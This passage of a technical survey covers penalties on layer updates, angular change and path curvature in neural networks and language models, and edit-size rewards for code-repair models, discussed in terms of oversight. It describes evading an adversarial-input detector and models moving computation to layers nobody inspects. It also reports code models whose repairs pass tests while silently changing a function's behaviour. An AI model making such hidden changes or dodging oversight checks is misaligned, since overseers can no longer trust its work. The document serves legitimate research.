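Ordinary training already tends to produce small residual updates. Karkar and colleagues cite earlier work in which the later blocks of residual networks refined their input only slowly, and in which each block moved its input less in deeper networks. They attribute this to small initial weights, which produce small updates, and to gradient descent mostly keeping the updates small. If so, a penalty strengthens a tendency that most residual networks have from the start, and an experiment on readability should compare penalized networks with ordinarily trained ones.

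Transformers show a related tendency, at least in part. In *Measuring Optimal Transport in Transformer Depth*, Quemy (2026) studied two small language models, Pythia-160m and Pythia-410m, trained without any such penalty. The states of many tokens at one layer form a cloud of points, which the next layer moves. Quemy compared the average squared distance the tokens traveled with the optimal transport cost between the two clouds. The comparison leaves out any shift of the whole cloud, because such a shift is always optimal.

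Where the method could resolve the difference, the network's cost was within about 10–15% of optimal, except at the last layer of the smaller model, where it was 14–27% above optimal. But the method could resolve the difference at only four of the smaller model's twelve layer transitions and five of the larger model's twenty-four. In most of the middle layers, tokens moved too little compared with the gaps between sampled points. Treating several layers as one step gave near-optimal costs there as well.

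Quemy also checked whether each token went where the optimal map would send it. In the smaller model, the rank correlation between actual and optimal moves was 0.41 at the first layer and 0.89 at the last. In a separate comparison of checkpoints, the correlation rose from 0.64 before training to 0.86 after it at the last layer, but fell from 0.52 to 0.37 at the first. Ordinary training therefore doesn't push every layer toward optimal transport.

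An efficient layer can still move every token a long way, as long as no other pairing would produce the next cloud with less total movement. A series of efficient layers can also take a detour, because the whole cloud can shift first one way and then another, with each shift optimal on its own.

### Detecting abnormal inputs from layer updates

*Adversarial Sample Detection Through Neural Network Transport Dynamics* (Karkar, Gallinari and Rakotomamonjy, 2023), a follow-up to the least-action work, comes closer to oversight than anything else in this line of research. It uses a network's residual updates to detect adversarial images, which an attacker has altered almost imperceptibly to cause a wrong classification. For each block, the detector records the squared size of the update and its angle to a fixed vector. A random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees, then labels the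 image clean or attacked.

The penalty is meant to make the network behave smoothly on ordinary data, so that clean images follow similar paths. Attacked images tend to lie outside the ordinary data, where the penalty does not directly constrain the updates, so they should stand out. The supporting theorem bounds how much the updates for two inputs can differ, and the bound gets looser as the inputs move away from the ordinary data. A looser bound allows abnormal inputs to be updated differently but doesn't guarantee that they will be, so this has to be tested by experiment.

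When the detector was trained and tested on the same kind of attack, the penalty raised its accuracy by an average of 1.5 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 1 point on CIFAR-100, but made no difference on TinyImageNet, a larger set of images. This detector gained most on AutoAttack, a strong combination of attacks, where its accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 88.9% to 94.1%. An older detector, which measures how far a network's activations lie from their usual distribution, gained 8.3 points on average on CIFAR-10.

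The penalty helped less, and sometimes lowered accuracy, when the detector was trained on one simple attack and tested on others. Karkar and colleagues suggest that the penalty reduces the variety of the examples the detector learns from, so the detector generalizes less well. An attacker who knew which features the detector used could get 14% of the previously detected attacks past it.

This is evidence that a penalty can make step sizes more useful to an overseer for detecting abnormal inputs. The detector does not interpret the hidden states, so it does not show what the network is computing.

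### Running a transformer as a flow

Kan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Control for Transformer Architectures*, brought the kinetic energy penalty to transformers with a model called OT-Transformer. They take the whole stack of transformer blocks as a single velocity function $f$ and apply it $M$ times:

$$X_{m+1} = X_m + \Delta t\, f(X_m), \qquad \Delta t = T/M.$$

Here $X_m$ is a matrix with one column per token, and $T$ is the total running time, which is 1 in the experiments on images, reviews and 3D shapes. The training objective is the average over examples of

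$$G(X_M, y) + \frac{\lambda\,\Delta t}{2}\sum_{m=0}^{M-1}\lVert f(X_m)\rVert_F^2,$$

where $y$ is the correct answer and $G$ combines the output layer with the task loss.

OT-Transformer reuses the same blocks, as a looped transformer does. *Energy-Entropy Regularization* (2026) penalizes only the distance between a looped model's first and last states, so taking a longer path between those states adds no penalty. *Dynamical Implicit Neural Representations* (2025) penalizes the sum of squared velocities, as OT-Transformer does, in networks that represent signals such as images.

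OT-Transformer's penalty is coarser than the one on residual networks, because each penalized step is a pass through the entire stack. One of the language models has 5 blocks and makes 10 passes, so its state goes through 50 block updates, but the penalty measures only the 10 displacements between passes. Within a pass, one block could move the state a long way and the next could move it back without adding to the penalty.

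### What the theorems assume

Kan and colleagues prove that their training problem has a unique solution if and only if $\lambda > 0$. With $\lambda = 0$, as in image flows without penalties, many routes give the same loss. With a positive $\lambda$, the best velocity at each moment maximizes

$$-\langle P, f\rangle - \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert f\rVert_F^2,$$

where $P$ measures how the remaining cost changes as the state shifts. This expression has a single peak, at $f = -P/\lambda$. Without the squared term it is linear in $f$ and has no peak unless $P$ is zero. In the optimal solution, every state travels in a straight line at constant speed.

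The theorem concerns an ideal problem in which the velocity can be any suitable function. It doesn't imply that only one set of weights is optimal or that gradient descent will find it. The derivation also treats each correct answer $y$ separately, so the ideal velocity can depend on $y$, whereas a real network has to work out the answer from its input.

A second theorem limits how much the output can change when the input does. Let $L$ be the largest factor by which the output layer's weights can stretch a vector. If $\lambda > TL^2$, then for two examples with correct answers $y_1$ and $y_2$, the model's outputs $\tilde y_1$ and $\tilde y_2$ satisfy

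$$\lVert \tilde y_1 - \tilde y_2\rVert \le \left(1-\frac{TL^2}{\lambda}\right)^{-1}\left(L\,\lVert X_1(0)-X_2(0)\rVert_F + \frac{TL^2}{\lambda}\lVert y_1-y_2\rVert\right).$$

For example, with $T = L = 1$ and $\lambda = 2$, the outputs can differ by at most twice the difference between the inputs plus the difference between the correct answers. As $\lambda$ grows, the bound approaches $L\,\lVert X_1(0)-X_2(0)\rVert_F$. The output layer alone would satisfy that bound if the blocks left their input unchanged, so the guarantee is strongest when the model does little computation.

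The proof requires $G$ to be convex in the final state, meaning the loss at the average of two final states is never higher than the average of their losses. Convexity ensures that paths toward the same answer never cross. $G$ is convex for a linear output layer with the usual losses for regression and next-word prediction, so GPT-style models meet this requirement. It generally isn't convex when a decoder with further transformer blocks computes the output from the final state.

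The condition $\lambda > TL^2$ may also fail in practice. In both image experiments $\lambda$ was 0.01 and $T$ was 1, so the theorem applies only if $L$ is below 0.1. Kan and colleagues don't report $L$. *OT-Transformer* (Kan, Li and Osher, 2025), an earlier paper on the model, divides the penalty by the number of entries in the state, which would make the condition even harder to meet.

### How much of the gain comes from the penalty

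OT-Transformer differs from an ordinary transformer in both the penalty and the repeated passes. Runs with $\lambda$ at or near zero help separate their effects. The table gives test accuracy. The continuous models had fewer parameters than the ordinary ones.

| Task | Ordinary transformer | Repeated passes, little or no penalty | Repeated passes with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, best result in training | 93.0% | 96.8% | 97.1% |
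| Cats and dogs, best result | 79.3% | 78.8% | 79.5% |
| Cats and dogs, end of training | 77.6% | 78.2% | 79.0% |
| Movie reviews, best result | 83.9% | 82.7% | 84.6% |
| Movie reviews, end of training | 83.7% | 82.1% | 83.7% |
| 3D shapes, best result | 87.4% | training failed | 89.9% |

On MNIST, the repeated passes account for 3.8 of the 4.1 points gained. On the other tasks, the penalty contributed more of the gain, mostly by making the repeated passes usable. Training on movie reviews failed at $\lambda = 0$, so the middle column shows a run with a very small penalty. Training on 3D shapes failed even with a slight penalty. The penalty's clearest benefit is therefore stable training, much as Finlay and colleagues found for image flows.

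The penalty helped less in an older design that runs each transformer block as a separate flow. There, the penalty left accuracy at telling cats from dogs unchanged at 75.6% and raised the best result on movie reviews by 0.3 points, compared with 1.9 points for OT-Transformer.

The most striking results are on text, where lower test loss means better prediction:

| Model and text | Final loss, ordinary | Final loss, OT-Transformer | Best loss, ordinary | Best loss, OT-Transformer |
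|---|---|---|---|---|
| nanoGPT, Shakespeare by character | 2.68 | 1.44 | 1.47 | 1.44 |
| GPT-2, Shakespeare by word | 5.18 | 4.96 | 4.91 | 4.87 |
| GPT-2, OpenWebText | 3.21 | 3.03 | 3.20 | 3.02 |

On the character-level task, OT-Transformer had 6.16 million parameters and the ordinary nanoGPT had 10.65 million. But most of the drop from 2.68 to 1.44 reflects overfitting in the ordinary model, which reached 1.47 before it got worse. Stopping its training at that point would have left a gap of only 0.03. The result on OpenWebText, a collection of 9 billion tokens of web text, is more impressive because overfitting doesn't explain it, though it comes from only one run of each model.

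None of the text experiments included a run with $\lambda = 0$, so they can't show how much the penalty contributed. OT-Transformer also used far more computation than the ordinary models. On OpenWebText both models had 123.7 million parameters, but OT-Transformer passed its state through the 12 blocks ten times, for roughly ten times the computation per token. The smaller nanoGPT version also made ten passes, for roughly six times the computation of its ordinary counterpart. Kan and colleagues report no running times and don't compare models with equal compute. A deeper ordinary GPT-2, or one trained for longer, might have done as well.

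The theory predicts straight paths at constant speed, for which a single step would be enough. Kan and colleagues tested how few steps would do on MNIST, using models trained with 20 steps:

| Steps at test time | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without penalty | 18.2% | 42.0% | 85.1% | 96.3% | 96.8% |
| With penalty | 17.9% | 46.8% | 87.1% | 96.6% | 97.1% |

With one step, the penalized model got 17.9% right, little better than guessing among ten digits and no better than the model without the penalty. The learned paths were therefore far from straight and steady. A heavier penalty might have straightened them, but Kan and colleagues chose $\lambda = 0.01$ because it gave the best accuracy in their tests.

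They didn't try to decode the intermediate states, although this would be easy in their language models. The output layer that turns the final state into word predictions could also decode the state after each of the ten passes. If the states followed a straight, steady path, an overseer could extrapolate from the first two decoded states to the model's final answer, but on paths as uneven as those on MNIST, that forecast would often be wrong.

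## Penalizing changes of direction in language models

Most current language models rescale the residual stream to a standard length before each layer reads it. Shrinking all the states together therefore lowers a penalty on raw update size without changing the output. Penalizing changes of direction avoids this problem, though it has other loopholes.

### Why the size of an update means little on its own

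Let $N(x)$ be the normalization step, which divides a vector by the typical size of its entries. Multiplying the vector by a positive constant $c$ makes no difference to the result, so $N(cx) = N(x)$. A transformer with $K$ layers then computes

$$x_{k+1} = x_k + F_k(N(x_k)), \qquad \text{output} = U\,N(x_K),$$

where the matrix $U$ turns the final state into a score for every word in the vocabulary. Suppose someone multiplies the word embeddings by $c$, along with the weights that write each layer's update, so that every $F_k$ becomes $cF_k$. If the stream entering a layer is $cx_k$, the stream leaving it is

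$$cx_k + cF_k(N(cx_k)) = c\,\big(x_k + F_k(N(x_k))\big) = c\,x_{k+1}.$$

The first state is $cx_0$, so every later state is also $c$ times its old value, and the last normalization removes the factor. The output stays the same for every input, but a penalty on squared update size falls to $c^2$ of its old value. (Real normalization steps add a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero, so the trick stops working when $c$ is extremely small.)

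Training may also shrink a model's states in a way that harms its accuracy. Nguyen, Vo and colleagues (2026), in *ControlJEPA*, fine-tuned language models with a penalty on how far the last layer's states stray from a straight line as the model processes a text. When they penalized the raw squared distance, all the states shrank and accuracy fell to 6.3%. In their setup, the output matrix is applied directly to these states, so shrinking them flattens the model's predictions unless the matrix grows to compensate.

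An update of a given size also turns the stream by different amounts at different depths. In GPT2-XL, which has 48 layers, the stream's length grows by about 4.5% per layer between layers 5 and 41, becoming almost five times as long. An update of length 1 at right angles to the stream turns it by 11.3° if the stream has length 5, but by only 2.3° if it has length 25. The updates in GPT2-XL grow at roughly the same rate as the stream, so their relative effect doesn't shrink with depth in this way. But for the same turn, a penalty on squared size would be about 24 times as large at layer 41 as at layer 5.

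One plausible reason for the growth is that a layer can't easily erase old information. Its input is normalized, which removes the stream's scale, so the layer can't determine how large a vector to subtract. It can instead write new information at a larger scale, which makes the old information a smaller share of the stream.

*LayerRoPE* (2026) describes this growth as well known and lists several remedies, such as scaling down each layer's input or widening the stream into parallel streams. Figliolia and Millidge, in *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026), argue that the outputs of late layers often don't grow enough to match the stream, so these layers barely change its direction. They point out that weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, worsens the problem by discouraging the large outputs that late layers would need.

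An alternative architecture, NAG, stores the residual stream's length and direction separately. Each layer computes an update, drops the part that points along the current direction, and scales the rest by a learned amount. This lets the network estimate how far a layer will turn the stream before running that layer, and skip it if the turn would be small.

Figliolia and Millidge compared NAG with ordinary transformers at five ratios of width to depth. NAG had the lower training loss each time, by 0.0118 in the shallowest models and 0.0285 in the deepest. Its streams also changed direction more in total, so a penalty that reduces such changes everywhere may remove something useful for prediction.

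Angles don't depend on scale, but a network can still reduce them without doing less. GPT-2 and some other models use a form of normalization that first subtracts the average of a vector's entries. Adding the same number $a$ to every entry of the embedding therefore leaves every layer's normalized input and the final output unchanged. Suppose a layer changes the stream from $(1,-1)$ to $(-1,1)$, a turn of 180°. With $a = 10$, the same layer changes it from $(11,9)$ to $(9,11)$, a turn of 11.4°. Llama models don't subtract the average, so this trick fails there, but a large fixed component that the layers learn to ignore could have a similar effect.

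### Suppressing the jump at the last layer

Shibata, Yano and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Final Layer Hidden State Jumps in Transformer Pretraining*, penalized angles throughout the pretraining of language models. They measure the angular change at layer $\ell$ as

$$\Psi_\ell = \frac{1 - \cos\theta_\ell}{2},$$

where $\theta_\ell$ is the angle between the stream before the layer and the stream after it. The value is 0 if the direction stays the same, 0.5 for a right angle and 1 for a reversal. For small turns it grows with the square of the angle, so it favors spreading a turn over several layers, much as the squared-step penalty favors equal steps. A single turn of 40° scores 0.117, while four turns of 10° score 0.030 in total.

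Many open models turn the stream only slightly in their middle layers and then sharply at the end. To measure this pattern, Shibata and colleagues define a jump rate, which adds up the increases in angular change from layer $\ell$ to the last layer $L$:

$$\zeta_\ell = 100\sum_{k=\ell}^{L}\max(0,\ \Psi_k - \Psi_{k-1}).$$

The last four layers of their largest model show how it works. The values are $\Psi$ multiplied by 100.

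| Layer | 27 | 28 | 29 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1.33 | 1.43 | 2.37 | 7.58 |
| With the penalty | 1.11 | 0.71 | 0.40 | 0.18 |

In the ordinary model, $\zeta_L$ is $7.58 - 2.37 = 5.21$. Starting one layer earlier adds another 0.94. With the penalty, each of these layers turns the stream less than the layer before it, so the jump rate is zero. The penalty reduces the last layer's turn from about 32° to about 5°.

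Seven of eight open models had a final-layer jump rate between 4.6 and 22.2. The exception, Gemma-7B, had its largest jump one layer earlier. The jump appeared even in a model trained to predict words from its middle layers.

Shibata and colleagues suspected that such models leave too much of the work to the last layer. Their training objective is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} + \lambda\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} w_\ell\,\Psi_\ell, \qquad w_\ell = \frac{e^{\alpha\ell}}{\sum_{j=1}^{L} e^{\alpha j}},$$

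where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}$ is the usual loss for predicting the next word and $\lambda$ is 1. The weights $w_\ell$ always add up to 1, and $\alpha$ sets how strongly they favor the end of the network. At $\alpha = 0$ every layer counts equally. At $\alpha = 1$ the last layer gets 63% of the weight and the one before it 23%, and at $\alpha = 3$ the last layer gets 95%.

They trained Llama-style models of three sizes on 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of educational web text and tested them on nine benchmarks of reading, reasoning and general knowledge. The table compares ordinary training to training with the penalty at $\alpha = 1$.

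| Model | Layers | Jump rate, ordinary | Jump rate, penalty | Average score, ordinary | Average score, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 170M parameters | 12 | 7.24 | 0.00 | 47.5 | 48.5 |
| 1B | 16 | 5.42 | 0.00 | 55.8 | 56.2 |
| 3.4B | 30 | 5.21 | 0.00 | 60.2 | 60.8 |

The penalty clearly lowered the jump rate, but its effect on scores is less certain. When Shibata and colleagues repeated the 170M comparison with ten random seeds, the average gain was 0.41 points, and the penalized model did worse in three of the ten. The ordinary models' scores alone ranged from 47.3 to 48.5 depending on the seed. The two comparisons of larger models used only one pretraining run per condition, so their gains of 0.4 and 0.6 points could be partly luck. The penalty did no visible harm and didn't lengthen training, though it raised memory use by 36% in the largest model.

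### Where the change went

Shibata and colleagues also tried penalizing the last layer alone. The last layer's turn shrank, but the jump moved to the layer before it. This would be expected if the model needs a certain amount of turning to get from its input to a prediction, since the penalty covers only one layer. An overseer who limits change at the layers under inspection may therefore move that change to layers nobody is inspecting.

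The full penalty had the same effect, but milder. In the 3.4B model, nearly all of the first 26 layers changed the stream's direction more than they did under ordinary training. Shibata and colleagues wanted this, since they regard a middle layer that changes the stream little as wasted capacity. So although their method penalizes change, it increases it in most of the network.

They publish the angular change at every layer of the two smaller models, so readers can add up the turning across each network. The values are again multiplied by 100.

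| Model | Layer 1 | Last layer | Sum over all layers | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 170M, ordinary | 25.6 | 13.2 | 105 | 47.5 |
| 170M, $\alpha = 0$ | 3.0 | 3.7 | 25 | 48.3 |
| 170M, $\alpha = 1$ | 26.4 | 0.7 | 83 | 48.5 |
| 170M, $\alpha = 3$ | 25.8 | 0.4 | 94 | 48.5 |
| 1B, ordinary | 25.0 | 9.1 | 106 | 55.8 |
| 1B, $\alpha = 1$ | 28.0 | 0.4 | 98 | 56.2 |
| 1B, $\alpha = 3$ | 27.4 | 0.3 | 104 | 56.1 |

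In the 1B model, weighting the penalty toward the end of the network removed the final jump but reduced the sum by only 2–8%. The largest turn in these models comes at the first layer, and in the 1B model the penalty increased the stream's turn there from about 60° to about 64°. For an overseer who cares about the largest single step, the penalty made the 1B model slightly worse.

The equal weighting at $\alpha = 0$ is closest to the penalties on image networks. It reduced the change at every layer and cut the total by about three quarters without lowering the average score. On a second training text, the score was 46.2, compared with 46.4 for ordinary training.

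I would want to know how the model did this before calling it a simpler computation. The layers may be doing less, or the residual stream may contain a large fixed component that makes every turn look small, in which case the computation could be as complicated as before. Measuring how much of each state is common to all inputs would help distinguish these explanations, but the published figures for angular change don't include that measurement. Nobody seems to have trained the larger models with equal weights either.

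### Paths across layers and paths across words

A language model has a state for each layer and each word of the text. A path through these states can follow one word up through the layers, as Shibata and colleagues do, or stay at one layer and move from word to word. Several recent penalties use paths across words, and results about them provide little information about how far each layer moves its input.

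Shibata and colleagues compare the directions of two states, whereas a curvature penalty compares the directions of two displacements. It therefore penalizes bends in the path, regardless of the path's length. For example, a path through $(3,-4)$, $(3,0)$ and $(3,4)$ is straight, although the state's direction turns by 53° at each step. A path from $(1,0)$ to $(2,0)$ and back reverses completely, although the state's direction never changes.

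In *Temporal Straightening for Latent Planning*, Wang, Bounou and colleagues (2026) found benefits from straight paths outside language. They trained world models, which are networks that predict how a scene will change after an action, with a penalty of $1 - \cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between consecutive displacements. In a maze, the straight-line distance between two states then closely matched the number of moves between the places they represented. Gradient descent succeeded 20–60% more often at planning an entire sequence of actions in advance.

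Their theory covers the simple case where the next state is a linear function of the current state and the action. It bounds how lopsided the planning problem is, meaning how much more sensitive the result is to some changes of plan than to others. If each step distorts the state by at most a fraction $\varepsilon$, the bound for a plan of $K$ steps grows as

$$\left(\frac{1+\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}\right)^{2(K-1)}.$$

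For 25 steps, this factor is about 2.6 when $\varepsilon$ is 0.01 and about 15,000 when $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, so a small improvement in straightness can make a long plan much easier to optimize. Greater straightness could also help an overseer judge a system's progress toward a goal from the distance left, but only if the overseer already knows the goal.

### Keeping a text's path inside a tube

Huang, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *Semantic Tube Prediction*, start from the hypothesis that a language model's states would follow nearly straight paths across a text if the model made no errors. During fine-tuning they pick three random positions $s < r < t$ and take the last layer's states there. They then add

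$$\lambda\,\big[1 - \cos(h_t - h_r,\ h_r - h_s)\big]$$

to the usual loss. The term is zero when the three states lie in order on a line. It needs hardly any extra computation, since the model produces the states anyway.

Their most striking result was in turning English descriptions into regular expressions, the patterns that programs use to search text. With the penalty, a Llama model with one billion parameters matched the accuracy of ordinary fine-tuning with one sixteenth of the examples. They gave smaller datasets proportionally more passes, so the penalty reduced the data needed but not the computation. The best $\lambda$ was usually between 0.01 and 0.08, and in some setups a larger value made accuracy drop sharply.

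The measured paths were far from straight, though. Without the penalty, the bracketed term averaged about 1.4, or a turn of about 114°. Unrelated points scattered around a common center would give about 1.5, because a step away from the center usually precedes a step back toward it. Huang and colleagues compare the paths to Brownian motion, a random walk, but the steps of a random walk in many dimensions are nearly at right angles, which would give about 1. The ordinary model's last-layer states therefore look more like separate points than like a path. With $\lambda = 0.08$, the term fell to 0.6, still a turn of about 66°.

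The penalty helps, but it isn't clear whether it does so for the reason they give. They also tested a plain curvature penalty on the angles between consecutive steps, and it did worse than every other penalty in their comparison. If straightness alone explained the gains, the plain version should have done better.

Nguyen and colleagues object that angles control the direction of a deviation and not its size, so a path can drift a long way from the line while bending only gently. They draw a line $v$ from the first state of a segment to the last and measure how far each state lies to the side of it, $e_t$, relative to the length of the line:

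$$V_t = \frac{\lVert e_t\rVert^2}{\lVert v\rVert^2}.$$

Their penalty applies whenever $V_{t+1}$ exceeds $\gamma V_t + \tau$, where $\gamma$ is below 1. If $V$ starts at zero, as it does here, and the path never incurs the penalty, each step keeps at most a fraction $\gamma$ of the old deviation and adds at most $\tau$, so $V$ never exceeds $\tau/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma = 0.95$ and $\tau = 0.01$, every state on such a path stays within a tube whose radius is 45% of the line's length.

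This raised accuracy on grade-school math problems by about 10 points over ordinary fine-tuning and about 6 over Semantic Tube Prediction. But accuracy depended heavily on $\gamma$. In one test, it was 86.8% with $\gamma = 0.95$ and 28.7% with the stricter $\gamma = 0.8$. The extreme case shows why a stricter setting can lower accuracy. If all the states in a text lay exactly on one line, a single number would determine the model's prediction at each word, and one number can't hold enough information to choose among thousands of possible next words.

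In the successful run, the line between the endpoints grew substantially longer, which lowers $V$ because $V$ divides by that line's length. The sideways deviation did not come close to zero. Dividing by a length stopped the model from shrinking its states, but it rewarded stretching them. Anyone who uses a relative measure of change should track both the numerator and the denominator.

### Training straightened and tangled models

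The best controlled experiment on curvature is in *Representational Curvature Modulates Behavioral Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (King, Fedorenko and Hosseini, 2026). Earlier work had found that language models straighten the path across words in their middle layers without being trained to. To test whether the remaining bends matter, King and colleagues compared the average angle between consecutive displacements over the last few words with the entropy of the model's next prediction, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many words.

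In GPT-2 XL and Pythia-2.8B, curvature correlated positively with entropy, but the correlation peaked at about 0.15, so curvature accounted for at most around 2% of the variation in entropy. To test for a causal link, King and colleagues nudged individual states in the middle layers. Nudges within the plane of the recent path changed curvature and entropy together, while nudges in random directions showed no reliable link between the two.

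They then trained nine small GPT-2 models from scratch on 100 million tokens. Three had a penalty on curvature at layers 7 and 8 (of 12), which produced straighter paths. Three had the same term with its sign reversed, which rewarded curvature and produced tangled paths. The other three had no such term. The straightened and tangled models predicted new text about as well as the ordinary ones. The straightened models had slightly lower entropy on all three test sets, and the tangled ones had slightly higher entropy on two. These comparisons used only sentences whose curvature had shifted in the intended direction, so they may overstate the effect on text in general.

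These models are close to the matched pairs needed to test readability, but King and colleagues didn't test whether the straightened states were easier to read. Their result suggests that the task only loosely constrains the shape of the path in the middle layers. If so, an overseer could require straight paths there without making prediction much worse. The same penalty at other layers consistently made prediction worse.

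Lower entropy isn't always an improvement either. If a model becomes more confident without becoming more accurate, an overseer gets less warning of its mistakes. King and colleagues leave open whether straightening improves calibration, the match between confidence and accuracy.

### Do trained models move faster?

Tomaz, Rosenblatt and colleagues (2025) report in *Momentum–Point-Perplexity Mechanics in Large Language Models* that training puts language models into a "faster, more decisive regime". Given what they measured, this is mostly consistent with the bias toward small updates that researchers have reported for image networks, although the two findings seem to conflict.

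They studied 20 open models with 135 million to 3 billion parameters, comparing trained versions with versions that had random weights. Speed here means the distance between the states of consecutive words, $v_t = h_t - h_{t-1}$. From it they define a kinetic term and a potential term:

$$K_t = \ln\big(\tfrac12\lVert v_t\rVert^2\big), \qquad V_t = -\ln p(x_t).$$

The potential term measures how improbable the word $x_t$ was under the model. The ratio of the kinetic term to the potential term was about 12 in trained models and 0.9 in random ones.

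A higher ratio can come from more speed or from less surprise. Tomaz and colleagues put the kinetic term at about 7 in trained models and describe it as "relatively unchanged" in untrained ones. Surprise was between 0.2 and 2.5 in trained models but could reach 6–8 in untrained ones. With the kinetic term fixed at 7, a surprise of 0.58 gives a ratio of 12, and a surprise of 7.8 gives 0.9. Both surprise values lie within the reported ranges, so better prediction alone can explain the difference in the ratio.

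The speed also can't vary much, because the measured states were normalized and so all have roughly the same length. Two unrelated states with 1,000 entries of typical size 1 would give a kinetic term of $\ln 1000$, or about 6.9, whatever the model had learned.

The image results concern how far each layer moves a state, so a fair comparison in language models has to follow one word through the layers. The training records that Shibata and colleagues examined allow this. In Pythia-12B, the jump rate at the last layer rose from 1.1 a fifth of the way through training to 10.0 at the end. In OLMo-7B, it rose from 4.9 to 10.3. The jump rate depended on the number of updates as well as the amount of text. A 170M model trained on 100 billion tokens in 20,000 large batches had a jump rate of 1.9, while one trained on the same amount in 200,000 smaller batches had a rate of 7.2. Ordinary training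 thus leaves the middle layers of these models making small turns, as the image results would suggest, but makes the turn at the last layer stand out more and more.

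## Rewarding the smallest edit that does the job

People can already read successive drafts of a program or any other text, so a penalty on the size of each revision is the easiest change penalty for an overseer to check. In 2026 several groups trained code models under such penalties, and their results show how much the exact form of the penalty affects what a model learns to do.

### Counting edits

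Suppose a function should add two numbers but contains the line `return a - b`. The line has four tokens: `return`, `a`, `-` and `b`. Changing the minus sign to a plus sign takes one substitution, so the Levenshtein distance is 1. Zhu and colleagues divide this distance by the token count of the longer version, which gives 0.25.

Another possible repair is `return int(a + b)`, which passes the same tests if they use only whole numbers. It has seven tokens. Reaching it takes the same substitution plus three insertions (`int` and two parentheses), so the normalized distance is 4/7, or 0.57. This repair changes 0.32 more than the smaller one does. Zhu and colleagues call that difference the excess edit distance,

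$$e(M) = d(M,C) - d(G,C),$$

where $C$ is the corrupted program, $M$ is the model's repair, $G$ is a reference repair and $d$ is the normalized distance. A model over-edits when its repair works but changes more code than the fix requires.

The formula uses only the size of the reference repair. Comparing $M$ directly with the text of $G$ would penalize correct repairs that look different, and these are common. In *BOOSTAPR*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to fix real bugs in Python projects. For 41% of the bugs it fixed correctly, the fix had less than 50% token overlap with the reference patch. The model also fixed fewer bugs when trained with a reward for resembling the reference (35.6%) than with a reward learned from test results (38.3%).

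*QiMeng-PRepair* argues for measuring edits in lines rather than tokens, because changing `a = b` to `a = c` replaces one token in three but alters the whole meaning of the assignment. In its experiments on Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware, the training methods ranked in the same order with either unit.

### How much models over-edit

Zhu and colleagues built a test set of 400 Python functions by adding one or two faults to each, such as replacing `<=` with `<`, shifting an index by one or reversing a sort. Because they added the faults themselves, they know how small a repair can be. The functions average about 10 lines and 110 tokens, and undoing the faults gives an average normalized distance of only 0.017.

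They asked models to fix the functions, in 50 settings that covered many model families with and without extended reasoning. Each model received a plain request to fix the code and, separately, the same request with "but keep as much of the original code as possible" added. The table shows some of the results. Excess distance is an average over the repairs that passed.

| Model | Pass rate, plain request | Excess distance, plain request | Pass rate, added clause | Excess distance, added clause |
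|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, reasoning | 91.2% | 0.060 | 92.0% | 0.033 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.8% | 0.070 | 93.2% | 0.056 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 82.0% | 0.232 | 78.2% | 0.171 |
| GPT-5.5, reasoning | 82.3% | 0.299 | 83.3% | 0.159 |
| GPT-5, reasoning | 71.3% | 0.438 | 78.5% | 0.228 |
| Average of all 50 settings | 81.5% | 0.195 | 83.7% | 0.131 |

These models predate GPT-6 Astra, so the figures may not describe current models, but they do show that a model can fix these bugs without over-editing. The two Claude models in the table changed little and passed most often, while GPT-5 made the largest edits and had one of the lowest pass rates.

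Neither larger models nor extended reasoning reliably prevented unnecessarily large repairs. In one family of open models, excess distance rose from 0.108 at 14 billion parameters to 0.127 at 32 billion. Extended reasoning made some models' repairs smaller and others' larger.

The difficulty of the bugs doesn't explain the large edits either. Models passed 87.4% of the time when the bug was a shifted slice boundary (the start or end of a selected stretch of a list), but their average excess distance on these bugs was 0.353, the highest for any type of bug.

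Zhu and colleagues had GPT-5.5 label 530 passing repairs whose excess distance was at least 0.5. About 64% added broad checks or fallbacks, 63% solved the task from scratch instead of patching the existing code, and some did both.

The most worrying group for an overseer is the 35% that changed the function's outputs or side effects without failing a test. In one case, GPT-5.5 repaired a function that logs processor measurements, but made it write a single JSON array at the end instead of one record per line. Any program that reads the log line by line would then fail.

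*CROCODIL* suggests that models' own coding styles may be another cause. In its experiments, five models wrote the same functions in Rust, then edited their own and one another's versions. The four open models changed their own code less than other models' code in 14 of 16 pairings, though the difference was statistically significant in only 7. The fifth model, Claude Haiku 4.5, showed no such pattern.

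### Three ways to reward small edits

An instruction to preserve code has to accompany every request. Training could make the preference last, but the reward has to balance keeping edits small against making them work. Three designs from 2026 balance these goals differently, and they differ in how low they score making no edit.

Zhu and colleagues subtract the excess distance from a fixed reward for passing:

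$$r(M) = \begin{cases} 0.1 - e(M) & \text{if the repair passes,}\\ -0.2 & \text{if it fails.}\end{cases}$$

A model that leaves the program alone earns −0.2, because every damaged program fails its tests. A correct repair of the same size as the reference earns 0.1. A correct rewrite with an excess distance of 0.4 earns −0.3, which is worse than leaving the program alone. The two earn the same when the excess is 0.3. In a 110-token function with a one-token bug, a model would reach that excess by making the right substitution and adding about 48 unnecessary tokens.

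This penalty could teach a model to fail. Suppose the model makes 16 attempts at one program, of which eight fail and eight pass with an excess of 0.4. The average reward is −0.25, and the failures score above it. The training algorithm makes above-average attempts more likely, so it would reinforce the failures. But if even one attempt finds the small repair, the algorithm reinforces that attempt by far the most.

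Li and colleagues also subtract a penalty for patch size, but they cap it. With a low enough cap, a working rewrite always gets a higher reward than a failed repair. But once the penalty reaches the cap, it no longer discourages larger patches.

*CROCODIL* multiplies instead. Its tasks come from pull requests, which are proposed changes to a software project, and the model has to apply the requested change to one function. The reward is

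$$R = \frac{1}{1 + 0.33\,D_m/D_h}\,\big(0.2\,b + 0.4\,p_{\text{old}} + 0.4\,p_{\text{new}}\big).$$

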